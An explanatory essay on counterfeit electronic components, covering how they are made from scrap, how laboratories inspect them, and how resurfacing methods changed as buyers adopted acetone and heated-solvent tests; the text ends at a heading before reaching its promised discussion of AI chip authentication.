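# How Counterfeiters Adapted to Inspection of Electronic Components, and What It Predicts for AI Chip Authentication

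## What counts as a counterfeit component, and how is one inspected?

A counterfeit electronic component is a part whose identity, origin, grade, age or condition someone in the supply chain has knowingly misrepresented. The silicon inside may be genuine, as when a chip pulled from a scrapped computer is sold as new or a working commercial chip carries a military part number. Reports of such parts became widespread during the dot-com boom of 1997 to 2000, according to the World Semiconductor Council's *Winning the Battle Against Counterfeit Semiconductor Products* (2014), a white paper from the chip makers' trade associations. Buyers responded with inspection, counterfeiters changed their methods to get past it, and both sides have kept adapting since. That history now bears on the newer problem of checking that a data-center processor used to train and run AI models is the one its seller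 or holder claims.

The trade has no single agreed definition of a counterfeit component. *NASA Counterfeit Parts Awareness and Inspection* (Abesamis and LeBlanc, 2015) reproduces the definition in US defense procurement rules for trainee inspectors. That definition covers unauthorized copies, used parts represented as new, and parts with a false grade, serial number, lot number or date code. Whether a part meets it depends on what the seller knew, which an inspector cannot see under a microscope. An inspector who finds sanding marks therefore calls the part "suspect", and only a later investigation can establish that it is counterfeit.

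### From the marking to the die

Counterfeiters alter only some layers of a chip. The outermost layer is the marking, which the maker typically burns into the top of the package with a laser. It consists of a logo, a part number that includes the performance grade, and production codes. A date code commonly gives the year and then the week, so 0347 means the 47th week of 2003. The package beneath the marking is a black molding plastic in most chips. The plastic encloses the lead frame, a metal structure whose outer ends stick out as the pins, or leads. Bond wires of gold, aluminum or copper, typically no more than 25 microns thick, connect the inner ends of the frame to the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. An adhesive, the die attach, holds the die in place. Some chips have a small circuit board instead of a lead frame and solder balls instead of pins. Others come in sealed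 ceramic or metal packages, which sell for more.

The maker marks a chip only after an electrical test. Automatic equipment tests each finished chip with a program of hundreds or thousands of lines, at −55 °C and +125 °C for some grades, and sorts the passing chips by performance. Two chips of different grades can therefore look alike except for a few printed characters, and much of the price depends on those characters. Abesamis and LeBlanc compare two versions of the AD585, an amplifier made by Analog Devices. The military version, which works from −55 °C to 125 °C, cost over 60 dollars more than the industrial version, which works from −25 °C to 85 °C.

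### Four kinds of counterfeit

Olney (2011), in *Counterfeit Microcircuits*, a set of slides from Analog Devices, divided counterfeits into four kinds:

- Used parts sold as new. The counterfeiter takes them off old circuit boards, straightens and cleans the leads, removes or covers the original marking and prints another.
- Lower-grade parts, or inferior versions from a second manufacturer, with a better part number. They typically work, but outside the specification.
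- Dies in new packages. The die may come out of an old package, and Olney called the result "extremely difficult to detect", because the package really is new and nobody has altered its marking.
- Useless parts, with no die, a bad die or the wrong die inside.

Many counterfeits belong to more than one group, since a scrap chip can be both used and relabeled as a higher grade. The "useless" group also has a loose boundary. Wagner (2019) shows a part in *Combating Counterfeit Components in the DoD Supply Chain* that was marked as an Analog Devices operational amplifier but contained a voltage reference die from another company. The die was a real circuit, but it was useless to anyone who needed an amplifier.

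Olney's scheme leaves out clones, which are copies that a counterfeiter makes from scratch. Sharpe, an executive at the American parts distributor SMT Corporation, warned in a later conference talk, *Clones*, that such copies can pass both visual inspection and electrical testing to the manufacturer's data sheet. Wagner adds unauthorized production, in which a factory that makes the genuine part makes extra units, or keeps its rejects, and sells them through another outlet. Few such cases were known when he wrote.

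### Where buyers meet them, and where they come from

Chip makers sell directly or through authorized distributors, which buy only from them under contract. Brokers have no such contract. Some hold stock, typically surplus from equipment manufacturers. Others look for a part only when a customer asks, and Abesamis and LeBlanc rank this second kind just above "unknown source" in their order of risk. Buyers go to brokers when authorized sellers can't supply a part, or can't supply it soon enough. A maker that discontinues a chip generally gives customers six months to place last orders and a year to take delivery, but defense systems continue to need obsolete parts. Shortages also send buyers to brokers for parts still in production. Those shortages have returned, and *CALCE Announces Presentations for 2026 Counterfeit Symposium* (Richman, 2026) lists a panel on the "renewed challenge" of rationed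 components and long lead times.

Obsolescence may explain less of the counterfeit trade than the defense literature tends to suggest. Wagner holds that the vast majority of counterfeits imitate devices still in production, which would make price and haste at least as important. The World Semiconductor Council also blames buyers who chase low prices and immediate delivery, and notes that authorized aftermarket firms hold billions of discontinued parts. The council's members compete with brokers for those sales, so they stand to gain from its advice to avoid brokers, though the advice is probably sound.

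Counterfeit components are mostly made from scrap. Circuits Assembly's *New Techniques to ID Counterfeit ICs* reports a 2010 estimate by SMT Corporation that recycled parts made up 80 to 90% of all counterfeits in circulation. SMT sells both parts and testing, but no better count exists for the period. The parts were generally five to fifteen years old. Workers heated the scrapped boards, usually over an open fire, until the solder melted, then knocked the components loose, washed and dried them, and sorted them by part number or just by package style. Chips from different makers with different functions could end up in one lot because they had the same dimensions and number of leads. Workers then sanded the parts, recoated them and applied new markings.

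Thomas Sharpe, SMT's vice president, went to see this trade in July 2008 and testified about it to the US Senate three years later (Sharpe, 2011, *Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the U.S. Military Supply Chain*). His figures for the component market in Shenzhen, which he toured with an interpreter, are hearsay. He was told that 30 to 40% of the goods that brokers sold there were counterfeit. He also heard that local buyers knowingly bought these counterfeits at a 70% discount, expecting that up to 15% might not work, while brokers abroad received the same goods as new factory product. The next day, in the city of Shantou, he saw for himself how parts were prepared. People washed components in a river and dried them on the bank, and sacks of parts had been emptied onto sidewalks for the monsoon rain to clean. He also saw bins of sorted brand-name chips, parts being counterfeited, and a sales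 area inside the facility. Slides from SMT Corporation (2011) include photographs of the riverbank. Sharpe testified that nobody in Shantou seemed to regard the work as improper, and that people there saw it as a green way to reuse discarded material.

### The tests, in the order a laboratory applies them

Inspection starts with the box and the paperwork. The inspector compares the purchase order, the packing list and the certificate of conformance, a signed statement that the parts meet the order and come from the stated source. The inspector also looks for records that trace the parts back to the manufacturer. Sometimes the date code alone can reveal a problem. One part in Abesamis and LeBlanc's course arrived in June 2003 with a date code for November of that year. Checking documents doesn't damage the chip, but it can't show that a genuine document belongs to the parts in the box, and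 the World Semiconductor Council warns that forged certificates, labels and moisture-proof bags may be indistinguishable from real ones.

Inspectors next examine the part under a microscope. The top and bottom of a plastic package form in the same molding step, so a rough top and a smooth underside suggest resurfacing. Factories coat the leads while they are straight and then bend them, which cracks the coating at the bend, and the cut ends show bare copper. Counterfeiters coat leads that are already bent, so the new coating has no such cracks and covers the copper. A scanning electron microscope lets inspectors compare very fine texture, and SMT's slides show genuine and suspect surfaces side by side at 5,000 times magnification. Visual inspection leaves the chip intact but examines only its surface, and by 2014 the World Semiconductor Council considered it usually ineffective against current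 counterfeits.

A solvent test checks whether a part's surface is original. A swab of acetone, or of a milder mixture of mineral spirits and alcohol, dissolves traditional blacktop, the coating that hides a sanded top, and exposes the sanding marks. The test finds nothing if the counterfeiter removed the marking without recoating the part, and since 2009 some coatings have resisted these solvents completely. The swab touches only the outside of the package, but heated solvents left small internal separations in both genuine and counterfeit parts, according to Circuits Assembly, so a laboratory should treat the heated test as destructive.

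X-ray fluorescence identifies the elements in a coating by exciting their atoms with X-rays and measuring the radiation emitted, which has energies characteristic of each element. Laboratories use it to measure the composition and thickness of the finish on a component's leads. It can detect parts falsely marked as lead-free, a very common form of counterfeiting, because old scrap often contains tin-lead solder while most buyers now want lead-free parts. Olney also reported lead-free parts sold as leaded ones. The test does not damage the chip, but it cannot identify the die, and a used part whose finish has the right composition will pass.

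X-ray imaging shows the lead frame, bond wires and die outline inside a closed package, which makes an empty package or a frame of the wrong shape easy to spot. *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026) shows X-rays of a genuine AD826 amplifier and of a counterfeit that turned out to be another company's product and apparently an assembly reject. The image does not show what the circuit does, and Wagner notes that unauthorized units from a genuine factory look right even under X-ray. Laboratories generally treat the method as harmless, but the World Semiconductor Council says exposure can shift key electrical values, particularly in high-performance chips.

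Acoustic imaging sends ultrasound into the part, without destroying it, and records the echoes from each boundary between materials. Inspectors use it mainly to find delamination, places where layers have separated, which the heat and impacts of salvage tend to cause. In one known counterfeit, delamination covered 57.12% of the die attach area, against an industry limit of 50% for certain packages. The same instrument can compare the top and bottom surfaces, or measure the plastic's acoustic impedance, which is its density multiplied by the speed of sound in it. The results are hard to interpret because careless manufacturing also causes some delamination, honest manufacturers may change their plastic, and some clone makers have begun to choose plastics that match the genuine impedance.

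Electrical tests vary widely in how much of a chip they check. Curve tracing measures current against voltage at each pin, so it checks only the few transistors connected directly to that pin. A functional test makes the chip do its job, and Wagner thought it would have been the cheaper way to catch the voltage reference sold as an amplifier. The manufacturer's own test covers far more, but it needs proprietary programs and equipment that can cost several million dollars, so outside laboratories rarely come close to its coverage. Electrical tests generally leave the part usable, but they can miss damage that has not yet made it fail. Olney showed used chips whose pins a counterfeiter had cleaned with acid. Over time the acid seeped into the plastic and corroded the metal on the die, and the chips failed in customers' equipment.

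Decapsulation comes last because it destroys the part. The laboratory opens the package with acid or mechanically and examines the die, including any maker's markings on it. This is the most direct way to identify the die, although a genuine die of the right type may still be a used one. A laboratory can open only a sample, and counterfeit lots are seldom uniform, so the sample may not represent the rest. The World Semiconductor Council reports that counterfeiters often place genuine parts at the beginning and end of tubes and reels, where samples are easiest to take.

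### Exemplars

Most of these tests compare the suspect part with an exemplar, a part known to be genuine. Without one, the inspector can be sure only of gross errors, such as a misspelled label or a missing die. Comparison with several exemplars may reveal a pattern. Sonoscan, a company that develops acoustic imaging, examined one group of counterfeits in which the delaminations varied from part to part and sometimes spread onto the face of the die. In the matching genuine parts, the delaminations were small and all at the same corner.

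Manufacturers have the best exemplars and know what to look for. They build secret features into packages and packing materials, and can often judge a part from good photographs. Olney wrote that sometimes only the original maker can tell good parts from bad. However, most manufacturers check parts only for customs and law enforcement, so an ordinary buyer has to rely on the tests above and whatever genuine parts it can find, which may be very few for a long-discontinued chip.

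### The standards in force

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes three standards on counterfeit parts. *AS5553E Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2025) covers organizations that buy parts and build them into equipment, from aerospace manufacturers to repair shops, which are expected to pass its requirements down to their suppliers. *AS6081A Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2023) applies to brokers and covers finding reliable sources and controlling and reporting suspect parts. Test laboratories follow AS6171, which sets out procedures for the methods described above, for some others, and for training the people who use them. Das reported that its 2018 edition was still in force in April 2026, with a full revision under way.

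These standards bind a company mainly through its contracts. US defense contractors subject to federal cost accounting standards have a further reason to comply, because procurement rules require them to run a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits, and the government can withhold payment if they do not.

SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016) applies only after a buyer has decided to use parts of unknown custody or parts from a broker, or has some other reason for doubt. Its scope states, "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic." Confirmation would require a known, unbroken chain of custody back to the manufacturer.

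## How did resurfacing change when buyers began to test for it?

A scrap chip can't pass as a new or better one while its old marking is legible, so most counterfeits made from scrap depend on resurfacing. Buyers learned to detect resurfacing by swabbing chips with acetone. Between July 2009 and November 2011, the American distributor SMT Corporation reported three more resurfacing methods, at least two of which defeated the acetone test. Its vice president, Thomas Sharpe, told the US Senate that counterfeiters were following the inspectors' progress. The methods clearly changed, but it is harder to show that counterfeiters changed them because they were watching the tests.

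### Sandpaper, blacktop and acetone

Sanding leaves fine scratches, usually running in one direction, which counterfeiters at first hid under a paint-like blacktop. An acetone swab could expose the scratches and sometimes the old marking. SMT Corporation's slides from about 2009 show one part whose marking test revealed a different part number and date code, and parts from 1997 that a counterfeiter had marked as 2006.

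Some resurfacing was so poor that it could be detected without a solvent. *Counterfeit Electronics*, a set of NASA slides by Hughitt, shows a resurfaced part from a medical product. The part's blacktop coating had peeled off in normal handling and taken the false marking with it. A coating that weak is a problem for the counterfeiter even without testing, because the customer may notice the peeling and return the parts.

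### The coating that acetone did not remove

In July 2009 SMT identified a blacktop that looked almost identical to a factory surface and that neither acetone nor the milder solvent mixture affected. The company announced the finding the next month. The fullest account is a 2010 article in Circuits Assembly by Sharpe and Lawrence Kessler, the president of Sonoscan. They warned that an engineer who relied on the traditional solvent test would conclude that such a part was genuine. A clean swab had been fair evidence that a part had no blacktop, but it now ruled out only the older kind.

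In September 2009, Honeywell Aerospace shared a process that removed the new coating with a heated solvent called Uresolve. The process could also remove the topcoat that manufacturers apply to most genuine components, so the loss of a coating no longer proved that a part was counterfeit. Inspectors had to check the surface underneath for sanding marks, which a counterfeiter's coating usually hides but a factory topcoat does not. An inspector who failed every part that lost its coating would have rejected many good ones.

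SMT then looked for conditions that would remove the counterfeit coating but not the factory one. It used another product from the same maker, Dynasolve 750, which dissolves cured urethanes, silicones and some epoxies. SMT Corporation's *Dynasolve 750 Testing* (2010) describes how the company soaked similar genuine and counterfeit parts for up to an hour at each temperature from 80 to 180 °C, in steps of five degrees. Soaking for 45 minutes at 105 °C consistently removed the counterfeit coating and exposed the sanded surface, while the factory coating on the genuine parts stayed in place. SMT immersed only half of each part so that it could compare the treated and untreated halves.

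The margin for error was fairly narrow. At 140 °C, the same 45-minute soak damaged a part that SMT knew to be good. SMT did not say in its slides how many parts or manufacturers its tests covered, although Kessler and Sharpe described "a wide range" and said that the refined process had not damaged the topcoat of any authentic component tested. That is encouraging, but the company that developed the test also supplied the evidence for it, and a topcoat outside its sample could behave differently.

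### What the new coating left behind

Solvent was not the only way to find the coating. Kessler and Sharpe examined the same parts with several instruments, and some of the traces they found are more dependable than others.

Some of the evidence came from careless spraying. The coating had run onto the upper part of the package's sides and into the small round cavity that marks pin one, where engineers start counting a chip's leads. A factory leaves the floor of this cavity flat and smooth, but under a scanning electron microscope, part of one floor looked rough where spray had landed. Other cavities in the group were completely clean and resembled those of genuine parts, so a more careful worker would have left no such evidence. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publisher, describes a similar case in a chip with solder balls under its package. Excess paint on the side had already ruled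 out a genuine new part, but the laboratory still used heated solvent to learn how the counterfeiter had worked and what the chip had originally been. The electron microscope then showed sanding marks on the nickel-plated top.

Sanding marks are better evidence than overspray because they come from removing the old marking, not from a mistake in covering it. But inspectors have to uncover them first, which uses up the sample.

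Element analysis gave a weaker result. The technique, energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy, identifies the elements in a surface from the X-rays they emit under the microscope's electron beam. The new coating was close enough in composition to the genuine surface, though not identical, that Kessler and Sharpe suspected it contained dust from sanded components, bound with a heat-cured epoxy. If so, the coating was very like the original plastic, and an analyst who expected an obviously different paint could easily have accepted it as genuine. The recipe is an inference from the spectra, since nobody in the account had seen the material being made.

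Acoustic imaging could reveal resurfacing without a solvent or a known genuine part for comparison. Operators usually scan a part's top surface for reference and ignore the bottom, but Kessler and Sharpe imaged both. The two surfaces looked alike in genuine parts and often very different in blacktopped ones. Comparing a part with itself is useful for discontinued chips, since genuine samples may be hard to find. The comparison may miss some blacktopped parts, though, and Kessler, who recommended it, was president of Sonoscan, the company that developed the imaging method.

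One acoustic image also showed two regions near the edge of a recycled part that were brighter than they should have been, and the two men could not explain why. Sanding might have changed the shape of the upper edge and bent the returning echoes, or heat might have altered the plastic. An unusual image like this can justify a closer look at the part, even if it doesn't show which process caused the bright regions.

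### What the harsher tests cost

An inspector can wipe a part with acetone in moments. The heated test takes 45 minutes, requires close temperature control and is destructive, so a buyer can apply it only to a sample. The change in coating defeated one solvent for six months, and it also turned a routine surface check into a sampling test, which can miss a counterfeit because nobody selected it from the reel.

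Harsher tests also make false alarms more likely. In Honeywell's process, for example, a solvent strong enough to remove the counterfeit coating could also remove a genuine one. Wagner notes that manufacturers have on rare occasions re-marked their own parts, which complicates any judgment based on signs of an earlier marking. He considers both false positives and false negatives common, even among experienced inspectors. Asking the manufacturer may settle a doubtful case, if the manufacturer is willing to answer.

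Laboratories responded by combining new tests with the old ones. Hewett's *Methods Used in the Detection of Counterfeit Electronic Components* lists a marking-permanency test, a blacktop test and a scrape test as separate steps. The German laboratory Safelab still combines tests. According to its *Our Analysis Methods*, staff wipe the part with solvent, shave thin layers off the package with a blade, and then apply a combined chemical and heat treatment. While scraping, they look for sudden changes in texture, hidden markings and abrasion. The cheap solvent wipe is still useful because crude coatings remain in circulation alongside better ones.

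### Parts with no coating, and ceramic parts

In June 2011 SMT reported a process that removed the maker's marking without requiring a new coating. The choice of solvent no longer mattered, because there was no new coating to dissolve.

Sharpe did not describe the process in his testimony or name a test for it, but the inspection checklist of ERAI, an organization that collects reports of suspect parts, suggests some possibilities. ERAI tells inspectors to look for signs of microblasting, which wears a surface away with a jet of fine particles, as well as sandblasting, acid etching and lapping, a form of fine grinding. All of these remove material, which can leave the corners of the package with a different radius at the top than at the bottom. In bad cases, the counterfeiter has removed enough material to expose the bond wires.

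When a part has been resurfaced more carefully, the inspector has to rely on texture. SMT Corporation (2011) showed the Senate texture comparisons at 5,000 times magnification, although the slides do not identify the process that produced the suspect surfaces. Such a comparison needs a genuine part, an expensive microscope and someone able to judge whether a difference in grain means tampering or just another production run. A later standard, SAE International's *AS6171/2A Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017), sets out separate methods for detecting remarking, detecting resurfacing and examining surface texture under an electron microscope.

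In November 2011, SMT reported that counterfeiters had found a way to remove and recondition the top surfaces of ceramic packages, which opened a more valuable class of part to resurfacing. Another distributor, AERI, had already received sealed ceramic parts in August 2010 that someone had sanded and recoated. Its photograph shows sanding marks running in one direction under the coat. AERI was surprised that counterfeiters would alter military-grade parts, given where such parts are used. SMT may have found a more refined process, or it may have described one already in use.

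### The rounds and the lags between them

The table gives the date an inspector or distributor reported each method, or the date of the first traceable report.

| Reported | Method | Trace | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2009 | Sanding under paint-like blacktop | Sanding marks beneath the coating | Acetone swab | Unknown, as neither the method nor the test has a clear starting date |
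| July 2009 | Sanding under a coating that resists acetone | Sanding marks, overspray, rough pin-one cavity, acoustic difference between top and bottom | Heated Uresolve, September 2009; Dynasolve 750, January 2010 | 2 months to a working solvent, 6 months to one that spared the factory topcoats SMT tried |
| June 2011 | Removal of the marking without recoating | Possible changes in texture, corner shape or package depth | No solvent applies; microscopic comparison with an exemplar | 17 months after the refined Dynasolve test |
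| November 2011 | Removal and reconditioning of ceramic tops | Sanding marks under a coat, in AERI's earlier parts | Visual inspection, in AERI's case | 5 months after the previous SMT report, 15 months after AERI received its parts |

The two-month and six-month figures are the most informative because both ends of each interval are known. They measure how quickly inspectors responded after noticing a problem. SMT had parts in hand, Honeywell's method to improve on and a commercial reason to hurry, so six months is probably close to the fastest the trade could respond at the time.

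The 17-month interval suggests that counterfeiters developed the new process in response to Dynasolve, but it isn't enough to show that they did. Parts resurfaced without a coating pass acetone tests as well as heated-solvent tests, so someone could have developed the process before January 2010 and sold the parts unnoticed for a year or more. If it was a response to the new test, counterfeiters took at most 17 months to develop it, and that figure includes the time SMT took to recognize the process.

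SMT's own slides raise the same doubt about July 2009. One set has a photograph labeled "Baked-On Black-Topping" with a note that the finish had to be scraped off. The set has no exact date, but it quotes a forecast that chip sales would fall 24% in 2009, which places it around that year. The coating pictured may differ from the one SMT announced, but hardened coatings may have been on sale before the company recognized them as a distinct problem.

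### Were the counterfeiters watching?

Sharpe testified that his company, SMT, had documented counterfeiting processes "specifically designed to evade" current inspection, and that counterfeiters were "most certainly monitoring" the inspectors' level of expertise. He inferred the monitoring from the order in which SMT found the methods, and offered no message, interview or seized document as evidence of it.

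Sharpe also had something to gain from this account. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the record of the hearing, lists him as vice president of both SMT and Liberty Component Services, an affiliated test laboratory. A later biography in CALCE's *Symposium on Counterfeit Parts and Materials* (2017) credits SMT with the largest in-house testing services among independent distributors. If counterfeiters adapt quickly, customers need a laboratory that can keep up. Sharpe told the senators that many techniques were already beyond the abilities of most open-market suppliers, and that defense contractors were cutting their lists of approved independent suppliers to three or four. SMT was well placed to be on those lists. This is a reason to separate what he saw from what he concluded, though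 it doesn't make his observations false.

Vivek Kamath, who ran supply chain operations at the defense contractor Raytheon, gave a similar account from the buyer's side. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that by the time his company had worked out how to test for a counterfeit, "they have figured out how to get around it." Kamath is a useful second witness because Raytheon did not sell tests, but he was not disinterested. According to the committee, Raytheon had learned of suspect transistors in night-vision equipment for Navy helicopters only when the committee's investigators alerted it. It is easier for a company to attribute such a lapse to fast-moving counterfeiters than to its own slow inspections. Kamath's remark, as the committee's chairman quoted it, also does not mention resurfacing.

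The methods themselves are the best support for Sharpe. After buyers used acetone, a coating appeared that acetone could not dissolve. After they found solvents that could remove it, SMT reported a process that left no coating to remove. Monitoring would also have been easy, because the 2010 article named the solvent, temperature and time, and explained which flaws had revealed the coating. A workshop could have read the article or heard about it from a broker who had.

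But other explanations fit the same sequence. A heat-cured coating is harder and lasts longer than paint, so a counterfeiter whose blacktop peeled once customers had the parts had reason to want one even if no buyer tested with solvents. Resistance to acetone may have been a side effect. Similarly, a process without a coating avoids visible mistakes such as spray on the side of the package.

Resurfacing could also have improved without anyone studying inspection. If buyers returned the lots that failed the swab test and kept the rest, brokers would have gone back to the workshops whose parts sold. Over time the better coatings would have spread, even if the people applying them knew nothing about Dynasolve. This kind of adaptation to testing requires only complaints and lost sales, which every seller notices.

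The order in which inspectors discovered these techniques may also partly reflect their equipment. A laboratory that begins to compare surfaces under an electron microscope will find subtle resurfacing that it previously missed, and the resurfacing will look like a new technique. AERI's ceramic parts show that a well-known report can appear long after the first sighting.

There is also evidence that many counterfeiters felt little pressure to improve. In December 2009 a chip fell out of its socket in a Boeing aircraft's ice-detection module. BAE Systems, which made the module, then found that dozens of parts from the same lot were used and had probably been sanded and re-marked. They had bent leads, inconsistent markings and varying sizes. In late 2010 a division of L-3 Communications saw the failure rate of a memory chip rise from 8.5% to 27% and sent samples to a tester, who reported a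 blacktopped surface among other abnormalities. By then the company had installed chips from that lot in more than 500 aircraft display units. Inspection on arrival had stopped neither lot, so a counterfeiter selling to customers like these could keep using the methods of 2008.

Testing probably influenced resurfacing, because the changes fit the tests closely and two people on different sides of the trade described the same pattern. It is plausible but unproven that counterfeiters deliberately monitored the tests. Dated samples would be better evidence than testimony. If a laboratory found acetone-resistant coatings on parts bought in, say, 2006, it would be much less likely that counterfeiters developed the coating in response to widespread swabbing.

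### Surface inspection from 2024 to 2026

Recent public reports focus more on new ways of inspecting surfaces than on new ways of altering them. This may mean resurfacing has changed little, but the public record is incomplete. The University of Maryland's annual symposium on counterfeit parts, where much of this work first appears, restricts its full presentations to attendees and members of its research consortium, as Das explains. The restriction makes it harder for counterfeiters to keep up with inspection methods, but it also keeps others from seeing much of what inspectors are finding.

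Some counterfeiters may have less need to resurface because they sell clones, whose packages are new and have no earlier marking to sand away. Inspecting a clone with solvent or a microscope would therefore reveal no traces of removal. In an abstract for CALCE's *Symposium on Counterfeit Parts and Materials* (2017), Sharpe reported that the exterior markings of clones had improved significantly, which in some cases made it easier for them to pass first-level inspection.

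For parts that do have an altered surface, the main difficulty now is that inspectors disagree. In *Objective Visual Inspection Measurement Result in Counterfeit IC Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, Pai and Zheng observe that AS6171 defines visual inspection but supplies no objective tools for measuring what the inspector sees. Inspectors judge texture, sanding marks and mold cavities by eye, and they reach different pass or fail decisions. Pai and Zheng, who work for the testing company Global ETS, propose using computer vision instead. Measurements would make results easier to compare and audit, but a change in lighting or exposure can alter how a good part's texture appears on camera.

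Better instruments address some of this. Das reported in April 2026 that separate AS6171 documents on scanning electron microscopy and confocal laser scanning microscopy were awaiting release with the rest of the revised standard. A confocal laser microscope measures the height of a surface point by point, so a laboratory can report roughness as a number instead of describing it. The 2026 symposium program also listed a talk from NHanced Semiconductors on AI-enhanced physical inspection.

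Another approach checks components on the assembly line, where manufacturers already use automated optical inspection (AOI), photographing circuit boards to find misplaced or badly soldered parts. *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging* (Weiss, 2025) applies deep learning to these images to authenticate the components. The cameras photograph every mounted part, whereas a heated solvent test examines a few and ruins them, so a bad chip in a mixed lot would be less likely to go unexamined. But the images show only the visible surface, and a counterfeit that took 5,000 times magnification to detect in 2011 is unlikely to stand out in an ordinary production photograph.

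The evidence for this approach is still thin. Weiss's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and he founded Cybord, which sells inspection software. He is listed to present counterfeit detection as an add-on to existing optical inspection software in *AI Infiltrates Inspection* (2026), an SMTA International conference session scheduled for October 27. Sharpe had a similar commercial interest in 2011, and buyers have the same reason to ask for independent trials.

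Academic engineers have also worked on optical detection. Purdue University's *Purdue deep-learning innovation secures semiconductors against counterfeit chips* announces RAPTOR, a deep-learning method for recognizing deliberate tampering, which the university says outperforms traditional tampering detection by up to 40%. Other researchers have proposed using the random microscopic texture of each chip's package as a fingerprint, which a buyer could compare with an earlier record. Sanding or recoating would probably destroy the match, however good the new surface looked. But someone has to record the texture while the part is known to be genuine, and it is years too late to do that for the discontinued chips that send so many buyers to brokers.

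## Why can relabeled chips and recovered dies pass electrical tests?

An electrical test measures how a chip behaves on one day, under conditions the laboratory has chosen. It doesn't show who graded the chip, when the factory made it, or whether it has already spent six years in a network switch. Counterfeiters exploit this in two ways. In relabeling, they put a false part number, grade or date on a genuine chip, usually after sanding or blasting off the old marking. In die recovery, they take a genuine die out of its package and assemble it in a new one. The silicon is real and often works, so the chip can pass the test even though its claimed history is false.

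According to ERAI's *Refurbished vs. Remarked*, a part can pass electrical testing, contain the correct die and carry the correct part number, and still be counterfeit because an unauthorized party re-marked it. The re-marking matters because a maker's guarantee rests on tests of chips it marked itself. Once somebody else has changed the marking, a buyer can no longer connect the chip to those tests.

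### False grades, speeds and dates

A room-temperature test is a poor check on a temperature grade because room temperature falls within every grade. A sound industrial AD585 amplifier should meet its specification at 25 °C even if someone has relabeled it as military grade. The false grade matters only at the temperatures that the military version is rated for and the industrial version is not, below −25 °C and above 85 °C. Transistors generally slow down and leak more current as they heat up, and an amplifier's accuracy drifts as it heats up or cools down, so a part that works well on the bench may be out of specification in an aircraft.

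Many buyers don't test parts at the extremes when they arrive, because doing so takes special equipment and more time. An industry interviewee in SMT007 Magazine (2024) described the same problem with clones, some of which work correctly at incoming inspection but may not work at temperature. His remedy was to cut the part open and check the die, which works for a clone because its die is a copy. This check may not reveal a relabeled grade, because the maker often uses one die for several grades and separates them only by testing.

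Even a hot and cold test can mislead, because a chip with a low grade didn't necessarily fail the test for a higher one. Dave Farquhar, who writes a blog about old computers, describes how Intel's manufacturing improved until too few of its Pentium processors were slow enough to meet demand for the 75 MHz model. Intel then sold some faster chips marked as 75 MHz. If a counterfeiter relabeled one of those chips as a faster model, it might pass a speed test because it really is that fast. But the next chip in the tube could be one that Intel had rejected at the higher speed, so testing the first chip wouldn't show whether the second would pass.

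The same uncertainty affects parts sold as upscreened, meaning they have passed extra tests for conditions harsher than the maker's rating. A NASA training handout (2015) counts these parts as counterfeit if they have not successfully completed that testing. Some of them would have passed, but the buyer paid for testing that identifies which ones do.

A false date is even harder to detect electrically, because data sheet limits don't depend on the year of manufacture. An unused chip from 2003 and one from 2013 should both pass. But the date affects how an assembler should handle the part. *Counterfeit Electronic Components Identification*, by Goetz and Varma, describes a Northrop Grumman program that required parts stored for more than three years to have their leads recoated with solder before assembly. A false date code could let an old part skip that step.

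Inspectors usually catch false dates by comparing the marking with the maker's records. ERAI's *Recommendations for Screening for Nonconforming and Suspect/Fraudulent/Counterfeit Parts* gives the example of a chip discontinued in 2000 that arrives with a 2013 date code. In *Detection of Counterfeit Semiconductors*, Warad, Sangthamma and colleagues report that the contract manufacturer Celestica found a similar mismatch in 2008 in chips from a broker. The package carried a 1996 date code, but the maker had produced no part with that name that year. An X-ray showed uneven adhesive beneath the die, and when the laboratory opened the chip, it found an old design year on the die. A more careful counterfeiter could have avoided the date mismatch by looking up the production dates and choosing a plausible code.

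### From ink to laser

Inspectors could easily check ink markings with solvent, which could smear or remove a poor one. Laser markings have no ink to dissolve, because the laser burns the letters into the plastic as shallow, pale grooves. Counterfeiters therefore needed lasers to imitate laser-marked chips, and by 2011 they had them. Olney showed counterfeits from that period with excellent ink and laser markings, and contrasted them with older counterfeits whose markings came off easily.

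Laser marking leaves its own traces. The depth of the groove depends on the laser's speed, power and pulse rate, and manufacturers control it closely because a deep mark can damage the die or the wires underneath. Goetz and Varma compared the markings on memory chips from an authorized distributor and from a broker. The distributor's chips had smooth grooves, while the broker's had rough ones with glass beads exposed in the plastic, which they took as a sign of improper marking. ERAI's checklist also includes burn holes, which suggest aftermarket laser equipment.

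These faults come from poor workmanship, like the sprayed coating that ran down the side of a blacktopped chip. A counterfeiter could avoid them by using a better laser or adjusting it more patiently, so although a rough groove is good evidence that a part is counterfeit, a smooth one is only weak evidence that it is genuine.

### How often suspect parts pass

According to Akhoundov, in *2025 Annual Report*, 24% of the suspect counterfeit parts reported to ERAI in 2025 passed electrical testing, 12% failed, and 64% had no reported electrical result. ERAI reported 748 parts that year and classed about 69% of them, or roughly 515, as suspect counterfeit. About 124 suspect parts therefore passed and 62 failed, so two out of three with a known result passed.

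Akhoundov concludes that almost a quarter of suspect counterfeits would get past a buyer who relied only on electrical testing. This figure is a minimum for the parts in ERAI's data, because every part without a test result is counted as a failure. He thinks the true pass rate is higher, because companies often report only failed tests to ERAI.

A bias in the other direction could make the two-in-three figure too high. When a company reports a part only because it failed an electrical test, ERAI classes the part as nonconforming, which means defective but not necessarily fraudulent. Akhoundov accepts that some of these parts would turn out to be suspect counterfeits if anyone examined them further. Electrical testing caught these counterfeits, but the 12% doesn't include them.

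ERAI's summary also combines tests of very different difficulty. A laboratory can report an electrical pass after checking a few pins or after running the chip at full speed at high and low temperatures. The figures support only the claim that passes are common among parts suspected on other evidence. They don't measure the chance that a counterfeit will pass a particular test, and they can't include counterfeits that nobody suspected.

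### How processor makers limited false speeds

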